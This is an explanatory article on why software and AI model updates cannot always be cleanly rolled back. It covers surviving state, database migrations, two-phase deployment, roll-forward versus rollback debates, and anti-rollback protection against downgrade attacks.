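# Limits of rollback: software and model updates that cannot be cleanly undone

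## What a rollback restores and what it leaves unchanged

Rollback means replacing the running version of software, or of an AI model, with an earlier one. Engineers use it to restore the last working version when an update goes wrong. File systems, databases and software release tools commonly offer some form of it, according to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on secure rollback in cloud computing. But an update that has run for an hour has usually had effects that restoring the old version doesn't undo. It may have rewritten files, sent e-mails or charged credit cards.

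### Basic terms

A *version* is one release of a program, usually numbered. A phone's maps app, for example, might go from version 8.1 to 8.2 overnight. *State* is everything a system has stored or changed that remains after the version that did it is replaced. A web browser's state includes the user's bookmarks, browsing history and settings.

A *deployment* replaces one version of running software with another, as when a bank's website closes for ten minutes and reopens with a new login page. On a single laptop the switch happens all at once, but a large online service runs on many servers, and engineers replace the program on a few of them at a time so that the rest can keep answering requests. Sandeep Pokkunuri of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out that the old and new versions run side by side for a while and may have to read each other's data.

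In a *staged rollout*, an update goes to a growing share of machines or users, so that faults show early. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* explains that developers who publish on Google Play, the Android app shop, can start with a small random percentage of their users and raise it over time. If users complain, the developer can halt the rollout so that no one else receives the version. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a web service whose new version fails on 20% of requests. If that version receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

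In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Marc Brooker, a database engineer at AWS, compares rollback with its main alternative, *roll-forward*. In a rollback, engineers replace a troublesome change with a version they already know is good, while in a roll-forward they replace it with a new version they hope is fixed. If an update breaks the search box on a news site, for example, the site's engineers can restore the previous version or find the mistake and release a corrected one.

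A rollback can look like an ordinary update from outside. Google (2018) told app developers with a bad release to either fix it in a new version or rebuild the previous version under a higher version number, so a phone can receive old code labelled as the newest. In CodeDeploy, an AWS tool for installing software on servers, each rollback is technically a new deployment of an old version, with its own identifier (AWS, *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy*).

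*Restoring a backup* acts on state. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a backup as a copy of files and programs made to help with recovery. A person who drops a phone in a lake can load last night's backup onto a new one and get back everything except what they added since, such as this morning's photographs.

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The database researcher Jim Gray connected the idea with bookkeeping in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), writing that accountants never alter the books but note the error and add a correcting entry. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. A compensating action need not restore the original state. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, gives the example of a traveller who cancels a flight and may not get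 the whole fare back.

### When a rollback is clean

This section divides the situation into five parts: the code (C), the stored data (D), the devices that run the code (H, for hardware), the outside world (W) and the people who use the system (P). A 0 marks each part as it stood before the update, and a 1 marks it after the new version has run for a while.

| Moment | Code | Stored data | Devices | Outside world | People |
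|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | C₀ | D₀ | H₀ | W₀ | P₀ |
| After the new version has run | C₁ | D₁ | H₁ | W₁ | P₁ |
| After a rollback | C₀ | D₁ | H₁ | W₁ | P₁ |
| After a rollback and a restored backup | C₀ | D₀ | H₁ | W₁ | P₁ |

A rollback resets the first column. It is clean when

C₀ runs correctly on D₁ and H₁, and W₁ ≈ W₀ and P₁ ≈ P₀,

where ≈ means that the update has caused no difference that matters. The world changes in an hour anyway, and nobody blames the software for the weather.

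The condition does not require D₁ to equal D₀, and usually nobody would want it to. If an online shop takes 300 orders between the update and the rollback, the owners want to keep those orders, so the old program must be able to read them. Restoring the backup, the more drastic remedy in the last row of the table, brings back D₀, which has no record of the 300 orders, even though the customers have paid and some of the parcels may already be on their way.

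For software on a single device, Pokkunuri's rule for the data half of the condition is that each version must be able to read what the other has written. A small change can break this rule. Suppose a new version starts compressing data before saving it to disk. Once it has saved a few files that way, rollback is no longer an option, because the old version has no code for decompressing them.

Going back to an older version of Firefox can corrupt a user's bookmarks and browsing history. The browser keeps both in a folder called a profile. If an older version opens a profile that a newer one has used, Firefox warns the user of this risk and offers to start a new profile instead. The user then has the older browser, but without their data unless they have also synced it to an online account.

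State includes more than databases and files. Brooker also counts caches (temporary copies that a system keeps for speed), requests waiting in a queue and half-finished work, and writes that once such state is corrupt, lost or leaked, rolling back cannot repair it. By 2022, the engineers who run DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, had learned over many deployments that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the update. They had also learned that testers often overlook the rollback itself, so its faults can reach customers.

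### What the tools actually reset

Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines. According to its documentation, returning to an earlier revision rolls back only the "Pod template", which describes which programs to run and how. A rollback does not reverse a change in the number of running copies.

In an example from AWS, its deployment tool CodeDeploy installs two text files and two scripts on a server, and the scripts create two more text files when they run. Before a rollback, CodeDeploy deletes the four files it installed. It leaves the two the scripts created and does not try to reverse anything else the scripts did. In a worse case from the same AWS page, the first deployment keeps some files that were already on the server, and the second deletes them and then fails for an unrelated reason. The automatic rollback reinstalls the first version but cannot retrieve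 the deleted files, so someone has to restore them by hand if the old program needs them.

Some rollbacks are clean. In an example from the Kubernetes manual, an engineer updating a web server types the version number as 1.161 instead of 1.16.1. Kubernetes cannot find that version, so the new copy never starts and the three old copies keep serving visitors. One command undoes the update. Because the faulty version never ran, it could not have changed the data or anything else.

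Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool Cfengine, and Alva Couch, a computer scientist, argued that even a better tool could not record everything and so undo everything. *On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) starts from a single setting, such as the number of tasks a web server handles in parallel. An engineer who adds 5 to a setting of 10 can undo the change by subtracting 5, but if the engineer sets it to 15 instead, the 10 can't be recovered unless somebody kept a note of it. Burgess and Couch compare this to multiplying by zero, after which no division recovers the original number.

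They distinguish a journal, which lists the changes people made on purpose, from the history, which lists what actually happened to the machine. Undoing the journal's entries in reverse order restores the starting point only if every entry has an inverse and nothing changed except through the journal. In their example, an owner removes a computer's firewall (the filter that keeps out hostile traffic), the computer catches a virus, and the owner puts the firewall back. The journal is back where it began, but the computer still has the virus. They conclude that rollback is well defined only if the whole system is closed to outside influence, which a computer on a network never is.

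That result concerns exact restoration, and operators can usually accept less. The shop's engineers need the old program to sell things correctly, even if some bytes differ from last Tuesday's. The condition in the notation above is weaker than the one Burgess and Couch show to be unattainable, so many good rollbacks are still possible. But someone has to judge, case by case, which differences matter.

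### Four kinds of lasting effect

Each of the four columns that a rollback leaves alone can hold its own sort of damage.

An update may leave a device unable to start, or unable to run long enough to receive the old version. This happened to many Windows computers in July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

An update may have changed the format of the data. The compressed files and the Firefox profile are small examples. A company that has converted a large database to a new layout has the same problem, with far more at stake.

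The system may have acted on the world in ways that a rollback cannot undo. Gray sorted a program's actions into three classes. Some, like writing a temporary file, need no undoing. Others, like changing a database record, can and must be undone by the system if the job fails. He called the third class "real" actions, which cannot be undone, and gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. Years later, in an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, he contrasted a word processor's undo button, which works because the program keeps the old values, with drilling a hole in a piece of metal or firing a missile.

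People may have adapted to an update before it is rolled back. They learn a new layout, write their own programs to fit the way a service behaves, or grow fond of a chatbot's manner, as many users did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A rollback is then a second change imposed on them, and users may have left by the time the old version returns.

### The competing views

Engineers agree that state can survive a rollback but disagree about what to do about it. One camp wants to make every change reversible before releasing it. Pokkunuri describes an Amazon rule of avoiding "one-way doors", or choices that are hard to take back, and his teams prepare and test for a rollback before each deployment. If a change would not be reversible, they split it, for instance by first updating every machine to read a new format and only later starting to write it (two-phase deployment). Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable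 releases and rollbacks* that a Google team that has released a suspect version rolls it back first and investigates afterwards, because engineers who write a fix in a hurry under a manager's watch tend to make things worse.

Others prefer to fix problems with further changes rather than roll back. *You can't have a rollback button* argues that a running web application has no version, only a current state made up of its code and everything the code interacts with, including databases, caches and visitors' browsers. Restoring the old code can therefore put the system in a state it has never been in. The essay recommends small changes that engineers can switch off one by one, and treats a complete rollback as a last resort. It disagrees with Pokkunuri and Hilton about whether a team can know beforehand that the old version will work on the new state. Pokkunuri thinks a good test will show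 whether it does, but the essay argues that once a release contains more than a few changes, nobody can reason about all the consequences of reversing them.

A third position comes from computer security, where returning to an old version can be dangerous because it brings back old security holes. If version 8.2 closed a hole in 8.1, an attacker can use that hole again once a device returns to 8.1. Manufacturers therefore build in anti-rollback protection, which makes a device refuse older versions. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* is about the conflict between this defence and ordinary maintenance. The protections it examines record every change as a step forward and cannot represent a return that the owner has authorised.

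An AI agent is a model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. It can quickly produce many of what Gray called real actions, which cannot be undone. One dispute specific to AI is whether to let agents act and undo their mistakes afterwards, or to approve risky steps beforehand. Microsoft's guide, written for ordinary business software, advises designers to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks and to bring in a person for high-impact decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered, and mechanisms that can undo payments or deletions were rarer still.

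The other dispute concerns access to old models. Some developers build on a model snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed while the company offers it, and some users prefer the model they know. Both groups lose access when the company retires the model. Owners of ordinary software can often keep an old copy, but most of the leading AI models run only on their makers' servers, so the company decides whether users can go back to an earlier version.

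## The case for making every change reversible in advance

Pokkunuri's teams can usually follow Amazon's rule against one-way doors by splitting a change that would be unsafe to roll back into two safe ones. The extra work is worthwhile because a rollback is fast. GitLab, which hosts software projects, needs about an hour to return its website to an earlier release and up to six hours to prepare and release a repair, according to its *Decide on the future of post-deployment migrations*.

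### How new data defeats old code

A *migration* is a planned change to the layout or contents of a database. It is *forward-only* if the old version of the software can't use the data correctly afterwards.

In the simplest case, the old program can't read the new format at all. MySQL, a widely used database program, stops with an error if someone starts version 8.0.34 on files that version 8.0.35 built. The manual's alternative is to restore a backup made before the upgrade.

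A rollback is worse when the old program can read the data but misinterprets it. In Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and exchanging data, developers can enlarge a number field from 32 to 64 bits. If they then roll back, the old program keeps only the lower 32 bits, according to the *Language Guide (proto 3)*. If a video site rolled back this change after a video reached 4,294,967,301 views, the old program would show 5, with no error message. The guide advises developers to keep writing numbers that fit in 32 bits until every program can read larger ones.

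Adding a value to a fixed list of categories can cause a similar problem. Old programs treat a field holding the new value as blank and return the default, according to Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices*. Suppose a shop's order statuses start with "awaiting payment", which is also the default. If a new version adds "refunded" and is then rolled back, the old program asks refunded customers to pay. The guide therefore recommends a default with no meaning of its own, such as "unspecified".

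A migration can also delete information that only the old version used, and that information cannot be recovered from the remaining data.

A forward-only migration prevents engineers from rolling back a release whatever the fault, even if the fault is unrelated to the data. GitLab's *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases* mentions an incident on GitLab.com in which engineers could not roll back because an unrelated migration had already run.

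### Down scripts and backups

Many database tools let engineers write a migration as a pair of scripts, an "up" script that makes the change and a "down" script that is meant to reverse it. In an example from GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, the up script removes a column that records when each user's details last changed. The down script adds a column with the same name and type but does not restore the dates.

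Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and a phone number for each of them. At 9:00 an update removes the phone number column. By 15:00, when the engineers decide to roll it back, 40 more customers have signed up.

| Situation | Customers | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00, before the update | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15:00, new version running | 1,040 | none (no column) |
| After the down script | 1,040 | none (empty column) |
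| After restoring the 9:00 backup | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The down script gets the old program running again but leaves the delivery drivers without customers' phone numbers. Restoring the backup recovers the numbers but loses the 40 new customers and every order placed since 9:00. The engineers could save nearly everything by loading the backup onto a separate machine and copying the numbers across, but they would have to write and check that repair while the shop's operations are disrupted.

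Reversing an added column causes the opposite problem. Prisma's database tool manual, *Rollbacks and recovery*, gives the example of an update that adds a column for users' display names. Rolling it back removes the column and all the names users have chosen. The manual warns that "a rollback does not resurrect data" and suggests editing the rollback script to save the column's contents elsewhere first.

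The developers of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, decided to abandon down scripts. Their specification, *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations*, explains that many migrations also rewrite data, which is often hard or impossible to reverse, and that the down scripts got little testing. It tells operators to restore a known-good copy of the database instead.

Restoring a backup can lose recent work. On 31 January 2017, somebody accidentally deleted data from GitLab's main database server. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company permanently lost the database changes made between 17:20 and midnight, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The incident didn't involve a migration, but restoring a pre-upgrade backup loses recent work in the same way. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers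 lose data this way whenever they return to an older version, because they need a backup made under exactly that version, and restoring it overwrites all newer data.

### Two-phase deployment

Pokkunuri proposes keeping the old version able to read the new data, so that nobody needs a down script or a backup. For example, a service runs on many servers and stores its data in XML, and the engineers want to switch to JSON, another text format. If they switched in one release, the first updated servers would write JSON that the others couldn't read, so the service would fail during the deployment, before any rollback.

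Two-phase deployment splits the switch from XML to JSON into phases that Pokkunuri calls Prepare and Activate. Version V2 (Prepare) reads both formats but still writes XML. Version V3 (Activate) writes JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Formats in storage after it has run | Safe to return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | XML | – |
| V2 (Prepare) | XML, JSON | XML | XML | V1 |
| V3 (Activate) | XML, JSON | JSON | XML, JSON | V2, but not V1 |

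A return is safe if the older version can read every format already in storage:

formats in storage ⊆ formats the older version reads.

Rolling back from V2 to V1 is safe because storage still holds only XML. Rolling back from V3 to V2 is also safe because V2 reads both formats, but rolling back from V3 to V1 is unsafe because V1 cannot read the JSON that V3 has written.

All of this requires V2 to have reached every server. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy. If that minimum were 95 out of 100, five servers might still be running V1 when the others started writing JSON. Pokkunuri coordinated a change in how a very large number of servers communicate in Amazon's DynamoDB, and checked at the end of each phase that every server had updated successfully.

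The engineers wait between phases, usually for a few days, which Pokkunuri calls the *bake period*. V2 may contain a fault that doesn't show until the weekend's heavy traffic, and the engineers can still go back to V1 until V3 writes its first JSON file.

The old data is still in XML after V3 takes over, so the engineers can't yet delete the code that reads it. They first have to rewrite every old file in JSON, which is called *backfilling*, often with special tools that work while the service keeps running.

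The same method works for changes that don't store data. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers send each other a heartbeat signal every five seconds, and a server that receives none in that time treats the other as failed and closes the connection. An engineer changes the five seconds to ten. During the deployment, updated servers send a heartbeat every ten seconds, so servers still on the old version close their connections to them. A rollback mixes the versions again and causes the same problem. A two-phase deployment first updates every server to allow ten seconds between heartbeats while still sending one every five, and only then makes the servers send less often.

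Some changes don't need two phases if the engineers have planned ahead. Suppose a new version of a shop's software adds a gift message to each order. A server running the old version might open an order to correct the address and save it without the message, because the old code has no such field. To prevent this, Pokkunuri's teams design their software, where feasible, to keep fields it doesn't recognize and write them back unchanged. Protocol Buffers does this by default, but its guide lists ways the fields can still be lost, such as converting the data to JSON or copying a record one field at a time.

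### Testing the way back

Subtle faults like the heartbeat are hard to find by reading code, so Amazon's engineers also rehearse the rollback. In what Pokkunuri calls *upgrade-downgrade testing*, they build a test system that resembles the real one, send it realistic traffic and take it through three stages:

1. They install the new version on about half the servers, so that old and new run side by side.
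2. They complete the deployment.
3. They roll back in the same gradual way until every server runs the old version again.

Each stage lasts long enough for every function and background job to run at least once. If nothing goes wrong, the change passes.

Amazon's engineers learned the details from tests that had missed faults. One test system had a single server for each service, and another updated all its servers at once to save time, so old and new versions never ran together in either. The order of steps matters too. When a data format changes, engineers update the programs that read it first, but when they undo the change, they roll back the programs that write it first. According to GitLab's *Deployments*, GitLab keeps a separate procedure for rollbacks for a similar reason, because some of its programs depend on the version of another and engineers have to roll them back in the opposite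 order.

Pokkunuri gives no figures for how many faults the tests catch. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for preparing a rollback in advance, from an experiment designed with robots in mind. The researchers built a deployment system that must have a rollback routine ready before it switches to a new version, and must approve or withdraw that version by a deadline. When they deliberately made the system fail, the running version matched the official record in all 600 trials, compared with 200 of 600 for a variant without these safeguards. The experiment didn't involve stored data, so it supports having the routine ready but not the claim that old code can handle new files.

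### Expand and contract

*Expand-and-contract* applies the same idea to database tables. Engineers add the new column beside the old one, move everything over, and then remove the old column. The technique began as a way to change program code safely. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits it to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk.

Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) works through an example that replaces the Name column in a table of users with two columns, FirstName and LastName, in six phases. The last column of the table below applies the test from the XML example and gives the oldest program that would still work on the data.

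| Phase | Program writes | Program reads | Oldest program that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new columns, empty | Name | Name | The original |
| 2. Write old and new columns | All three | Name | The original |
| 3. Backfill the existing rows | All three | Name | The original |
| 4. Read the new columns | All three | FirstName, LastName | The original |
| 5. Stop writing Name | FirstName, LastName | FirstName, LastName | Phase 4 |
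| 6. Remove Name | FirstName, LastName | FirstName, LastName | Phase 5 |

Through phase 4 the engineers can roll back completely, because the program still writes every name change to the old column. In phase 5 the old column starts to go out of date. If a user named Jane Smith becomes Jane Jones, the original program, if restored, would call her Jane Smith. The engineers could still repair the old column from the two new ones. In phase 6 they delete the old column, which Microsoft calls the irreversible step. Microsoft recommends running the backfill in batches of 1,000 rows, since one huge update can lock the table while customers are using it.

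Writing everything twice is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's sample code, as printed, builds Name from the stored first and last names before replacing them with the new ones. Run that way, it would leave "Jane Smith" in the old column even in phase 2, and a rollback that looked safe would bring back her old name.

Some new data can't be represented in the old format, so writing to both formats doesn't always make a rollback safe. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, describes a blogging site whose posts are either published or not. To add posts for paying members only, the engineers create a column with the values "draft", "members" and "public", and for a while the program fills in both the old column and the new one. But the old column can only hold yes or no. If a members-only post is marked as published, the old program shows it to everyone, and if it is marked as unpublished, paying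 members can't read it. Hodgson doesn't say which to choose. The owners can avoid the problem by blocking members-only posts until they are sure they won't roll back, but then the rollback is safe only because nobody is using the new feature.

### The point of no return

Pokkunuri concedes that engineers can roll back either phase of a two-phase deployment, but not both. After Activate, they can return to V2 at any time, but to V1 only if someone converts the new files back. The bake period gives them time to find faults in V2 while they can still return to V1.

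Other systems also postpone the point after which an update can't be rolled back. *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* (Fan and Zhou) describes an upgrade of Kubernetes' own management programs in Google's managed Kubernetes service. The new programs at first behave like the old version, and the customer can roll back during a trial period they set at between six hours and seven days. When it ends, the service automatically switches on the new features and no longer allows rollback. The design behind this, Kubernetes' *KEP-4330* (2023), holds back data that only the new version can read until the later stages of an upgrade. In StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, operators can reverse a major release until they give the final command to delete the deployment record, according to StarlingX's *Manual Rollback Host Software Deployment*.

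GitLab keeps its hardest-to-reverse database changes separate from its ordinary releases. Engineers can update the website several times a day, but release managers start these *post-deployment migrations* by hand. After a migration runs, the team can't roll back to any release from before it, so release managers delay migrations when they want to be able to roll back.

In 2026 GitLab went further and barred post-deployment migrations from security fixes by default. Only 16 of the roughly 1,274 security fixes it had released included one. Most of those migrations were cleanup that could wait, but in one case the migration was itself the fix, so GitLab lets authorised staff approve exceptions.

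### What reversibility costs

Splitting a change takes time. Hodgson estimates that a practised team that can deploy at any time can finish an expand-and-contract change in an hour or two, while a team that deploys every two weeks needs a month or two. At GitLab, removing a single column takes three releases. Developers make the program ignore the column in the first release, delete the column in the second, and remove the instruction to ignore it in the third. GitLab publishes a release each month, so the process takes about two months, most of it waiting.

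Two-way changes also need more storage and more code. Until developers remove the old column, the database stores every name twice. Microsoft considers the extra storage minor for a column of names, but copying a large table can take hours and strain the database, so GitLab does it gradually in the background. In Kubernetes, developers who finish a feature in version 1.28 have to leave the switch for turning it off in the code until version 1.31. If they later change how the feature behaves for existing users, they have to keep the old behaviour as well.

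The last step, removing the old column, is the easiest to neglect. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to finish it, because users already have the new feature and nobody is waiting for the cleanup. The program then keeps writing everything twice, and every new developer has to work out why.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often releases fail and how much an outage costs. By GitLab's figures, a rollback saves about five hours of outage compared with a repair. If one release in fifty needs a rollback, preparing for it saves an average of 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 hours of outage per release. Hodgson puts the preparation at one or two hours' work for each change, so it breaks even when an hour of outage costs as much as 10 to 20 hours of an engineer's time. A busy online shop can lose that much within minutes of going down. An outage of an office's internal holiday calendar may never cost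 that much, and its owners could sensibly take it offline on a Sunday and change everything at once. Hodgson gives much the same advice to any team that can tolerate some downtime.

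## The case for repairing forward instead of going back

Some engineers think that preparing for rollbacks provides less safety than it seems to. The software engineer Dan McKinley sets out their case in his February 2017 essay *You can't have a rollback button*. Others had made similar arguments earlier. Turnbull (2012), in *Rollback*, told operations staff that rollback is "a fantasy" and that any vendor who claims to offer it is lying. In 2011 John Vincent advised teams to "always be rolling forward", a line that Bird (2011) quotes in order to attack it in *Rolling Forward and Other Deployment Myths*.

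### Why there may be no old version to return to

McKinley starts from the idea that a running web application has only a current state, which includes other copies of the program running at the same time. Restoring old code changes only one part of that state.

Suppose a news site installs an update at noon and rolls it back at 12:20. The servers run the old code again, but the database contains comments that the new version saved, and the cache contains pages that it built. A reader who opened the site at 12:10 still has the new version's script in the browser, which may send requests that the old code can't handle. The old code hadn't run with this mix of data, pages and scripts before the update, so it may fail even though it worked that morning.

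McKinley demonstrates the problem with a program that displays one number. The number, 1, is stored in a database, and the program keeps a copy in a cache. Version 1 checks the cache first, reads the database only if the cache is empty, and converts the value it finds into a number. Version 2 has a bug that makes it write the letter x to the cache, then crash when it tries to convert x into a number for the database.

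| Moment | Program | Database | Cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 1 | 1 | 1 | Displays 1 |
| After the update | Version 2 | 1 | x | Crashes |
| After the rollback | Version 1 | 1 | x | Crashes |
| After the forward repair | New version | 1 | 1 | Displays 1 |

After the rollback, version 1 finds the x in the cache and crashes too, although its code hasn't changed. McKinley's repair is a new version that checks whether the cached value is a number. If it isn't, the program reads the database instead and puts the correct value in the cache.

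The engineers could also have rolled back and emptied the cache, and version 1 would then have fetched the correct value, 1, from the database. On a large site, however, emptying the cache sends every request to the database at once, which may start an overload that keeps itself going. The forward repair also depends on some luck, because it needs the database to still hold the right number. If version 2 had written x there too, the new version would have had nothing correct to read.

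The example exposes a gap in Pokkunuri's preparations. Two-phase deployment lets the old version read a format that engineers have planned, but they did not plan for the x. Tests have a similar limit. If a test had triggered the bug, the engineers would have fixed it before the release, so nobody has tested what most of the faults that reach customers leave behind.

Hilton advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to roll back anyway, while the current release is working well. MongoDB's *Safe Software Deployments* recommends rehearsing in a test environment, because most companies try out their rollbacks only on the live system. Rehearsals can catch incompatible formats and broken tools, but they start from a healthy release, unlike most real rollbacks.

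### Whether an easy way back encourages risk

McKinley also argues that developers who think they can quickly reverse their mistakes will take more foolish risks, and that someone is more likely to press a prominent rollback button carelessly in an emergency. Safety engineers call the first effect *risk compensation*. The usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt, though researchers have long disputed how large the effect is. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. If an agent's mistakes are easy to undo, its developers may let it act when it is less sure what the user wants.

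Neither McKinley's essay nor the paper on agents measures the effect. The nearest experimental evidence is O'Hara and Payne's *Planning and the user interface* (1999), in which people solved a puzzle on a computer. When moves were harder to undo, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Two further experiments imposed a delay after every move and found the same in another puzzle and in an office task. This supports the idea that people think less when mistakes are easy to undo. It doesn't show that they end up worse off, since someone who tries things out may finish sooner than someone who plans.

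A survey by DORA (2025), Google's research programme on software teams, found some evidence for going back. It asked developers how often they used the undo features of their version control system, which records every edit to a program's code. AI tools improved team performance more where developers used these features more often. DORA's explanation is that undo works as a "psychological safety net" that lets teams experiment with confidence. Using the features more often did not directly make releases more stable. The survey compares developers' own reports, and undoing an edit in version control is easier than returning a live website to an earlier release. McKinley's claim about risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on deployments.

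The same criticism could apply to the tools McKinley prefers. stdlib's *The Peltzman Effect*, a summary of another engineer's essay, lists feature flags among the safety nets that make developers less careful.

### Off switches and small changes

A *feature flag* is a setting that a program checks to decide whether to run certain code. McKinley wants teams to install new code with its flag off, so that installing it changes nothing for users. Even if the new code is complicated, a reviewer can easily check that the flag is off. The team then turns the feature on for a growing share of requests, as in a staged rollout. If something goes wrong, the team turns the feature off and repairs it in relative calm.

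Repairing forward can also be faster. GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021) reports that engineers there can disable a change in seconds with a feature flag, while rolling back a deployment could take minutes.

If switching off isn't enough, McKinley would rather reverse one small change and release the result as a new version than go back to the whole previous release. In a version control system, the reversal is a new edit that deletes the lines the old one added and restores the lines it deleted. Engineers at Google can create one by clicking a button, according to jmmv.dev (2018), an engineer's blog. Repeated reversals can become confusing, though. In the history of Bazel, Google's tool for building software, one entry is titled as a rollback but puts a feature back, because it reverses an earlier reversal.

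Turning off a flag is "a rollback of a single feature", as Real Python, a website for programmers, describes it, and it leaves stored data unchanged. If the bug in McKinley's example had been behind a flag, turning the flag off would have stopped the program from writing another x, but the x already in the cache would still have caused a crash. Gradual activation might not have helped either. If 1% of requests run the new code and all requests read the same cache, one bad value can break the page for everyone.

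Flags also add to what engineers have to test. Minotto, in *Feature Flags*, points out that two flags have four possible combinations and three have eight. Twenty flags have more than a million, too many for any team to test. Teams therefore need to delete old flags. Reusing an old flag can also be disastrous, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

### Repairs written in a hurry

Advocates of rollback distrust hurried repairs. Hilton warns that even a successful repair may uncover other faults, and that each repair takes the system further from a version the team knows is good.

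In 2021 GitLab's engineers could send a repair through the full release process or install a "hot patch", which was quicker but bypassed that process. GitLab's *FY22 Q1 Delivery OKR*, a list of goals for the quarter, included replacing all hot patches with rollbacks.

A forward repair also requires someone to find the fault. According to Surfing Complexity (2026), a blog about software failures, people responding to an outage often undo a recent change simply because the trouble began soon after it, which is much weaker evidence than they would need to correct the code. Jennifer Mace of Google, writing for O'Reilly, classes rollback as a "generic mitigation", an action that helps in many kinds of outage.

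Visser, an engineer responsible for keeping online services running, once worked for a large website that had always repaired forward. At one stage, its release days began at nine in the morning with more than a dozen people in a war room and ran well into the evening. One week, errors rose as soon as Visser started the release. Visser traced them to a few lines of code, but the people who wrote that code were asleep nine time zones away, so Visser rolled the site back for the first time in its ten-year history. Colleagues were outraged because many engineers' work now had to wait a week, but rollback eventually became the default.

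PayPal had a worse experience, according to AKF Partners' *Failing to design for rollback is designing for failure*. PayPal, then owned by eBay, had decided that preparing rollbacks wasn't worth the cost. A release that changed the timing of payments then disrupted transactions for days, and eBay's chief executive apologised to customers. PayPal's technology chief said afterwards that the core of a rollback system took as little as two weeks to build. AKF Partners is a consultancy that sells help with this kind of preparation, and one of its founders was eBay's technology chief, so it has both inside knowledge and an interest in the story.

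Microsoft researchers examined 152 serious incidents in Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, for *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022). According to a summary by Satarin (2023), engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rolling back and 7.9% by fixing the code. Fixing code or settings by hand took significantly longer. Even for incidents caused by wrong settings, which can be simple to correct, engineers rolled back in 47% of cases and corrected the setting in 21%.

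These figures favour rollback, but less than they seem to. Engineers presumably rolled back when they thought it would work, so the incidents they repaired in other ways may have been harder. Most incidents ended without a rollback. Goedecke writes in *Keep incidents boring* that engineers resolve 99 out of 100 incidents by waiting or by rolling back a recent change, but in the Teams study, rollbacks, problems that passed by themselves and fixes by outside parties add up to only 46% of incidents.

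### First response or last resort

Both camps favour small changes, released gradually. Amazon installs a new version on one machine first and then in waves, according to Graphite, a company that makes tools for developers. AKF Partners, which insists on rollback, also wants developers to be able to turn features on and off separately.

The disagreement is about when to restore the whole previous version. Hilton does it as soon as a team reasonably suspects an error in a new release, and some companies have automated the decision. Slack, the workplace messaging company, already alerted engineers to bad deployments, but it saw "dramatic improvement" only after introducing automatic rollbacks, according to its own account, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025).

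McKinley treats a complete rollback as a last resort, and Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, wants a person to supervise it. Its engineers warn that whatever made a deployment fail can also make the rollback fail. If the deployment stopped because a password had expired, for example, the rollback will stop for the same reason.

Much of the dispute comes down to the size of a release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that undoing any one change has a 1% chance of causing harm and that the chances are independent. The risk of undoing a release with *n* changes is

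1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 1% for one change and about 40% for fifty. If the release contains only one change, a complete rollback restores the same code as McKinley's small reversal, and the two camps have little left to argue about. YunoJuno's *Roll forward, not rollback* makes a related point, that once deployments are small enough, finding and fixing a bug becomes easier than going back.

With fifty changes, reversing only the faulty one is much safer, but the engineers have to know which one it is. Rolling back all fifty avoids the search but may break something else. Goedecke, who strongly prefers rollback to hurried repairs, gives the example of a team that rolls back its user accounts service without good reason and removes a change that the payments service needs, leaving the company with two incidents.

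Stephan Schulze, a technology chief interviewed in Project A's *To roll back or not to roll back?*, takes a middle position. He says engineers should first check whether the fault has affected any data, and should probably roll back if they found it soon after the release. AWS favours automatic rollback, but says a team can wait for a new release that fixes the fault if it seems to be specific to one environment, such as a single region.

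Schulze's check is hard to make in the first minutes of an outage. In McKinley's example, the engineers might learn about the bad value only when version 1 crashed as well. McKinley acknowledges that this failed rollback did no further damage, so the engineers would have lost only a little time by trying it first. Rolling back is dangerous when the old version can still run and overwrites good data.

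## The case for blocking a return to old versions

McKinley and Hilton disagree about when a team should return to an old version, but both assume that the team makes the decision. An attacker who has broken into a device may also want to restore an old version, to exploit its security holes. Anti-rollback protection is meant to prevent the attacker from doing so.

### Why a signature is not enough

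Phones and most modern PCs check who made their software before running it. The maker attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature shows that the software came from the maker and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is still safe. If a phone maker signs version 8.1 in 2024 and finds a security hole in it a year later, the signature on 8.1 remains valid.

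A *downgrade attack* replaces current software with an older, correctly signed version that has a known hole. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker whose control of a phone would end when it restarts. The attacker uses this temporary access to install an older version with a hole that allows permanent control, and can then turn off updates.

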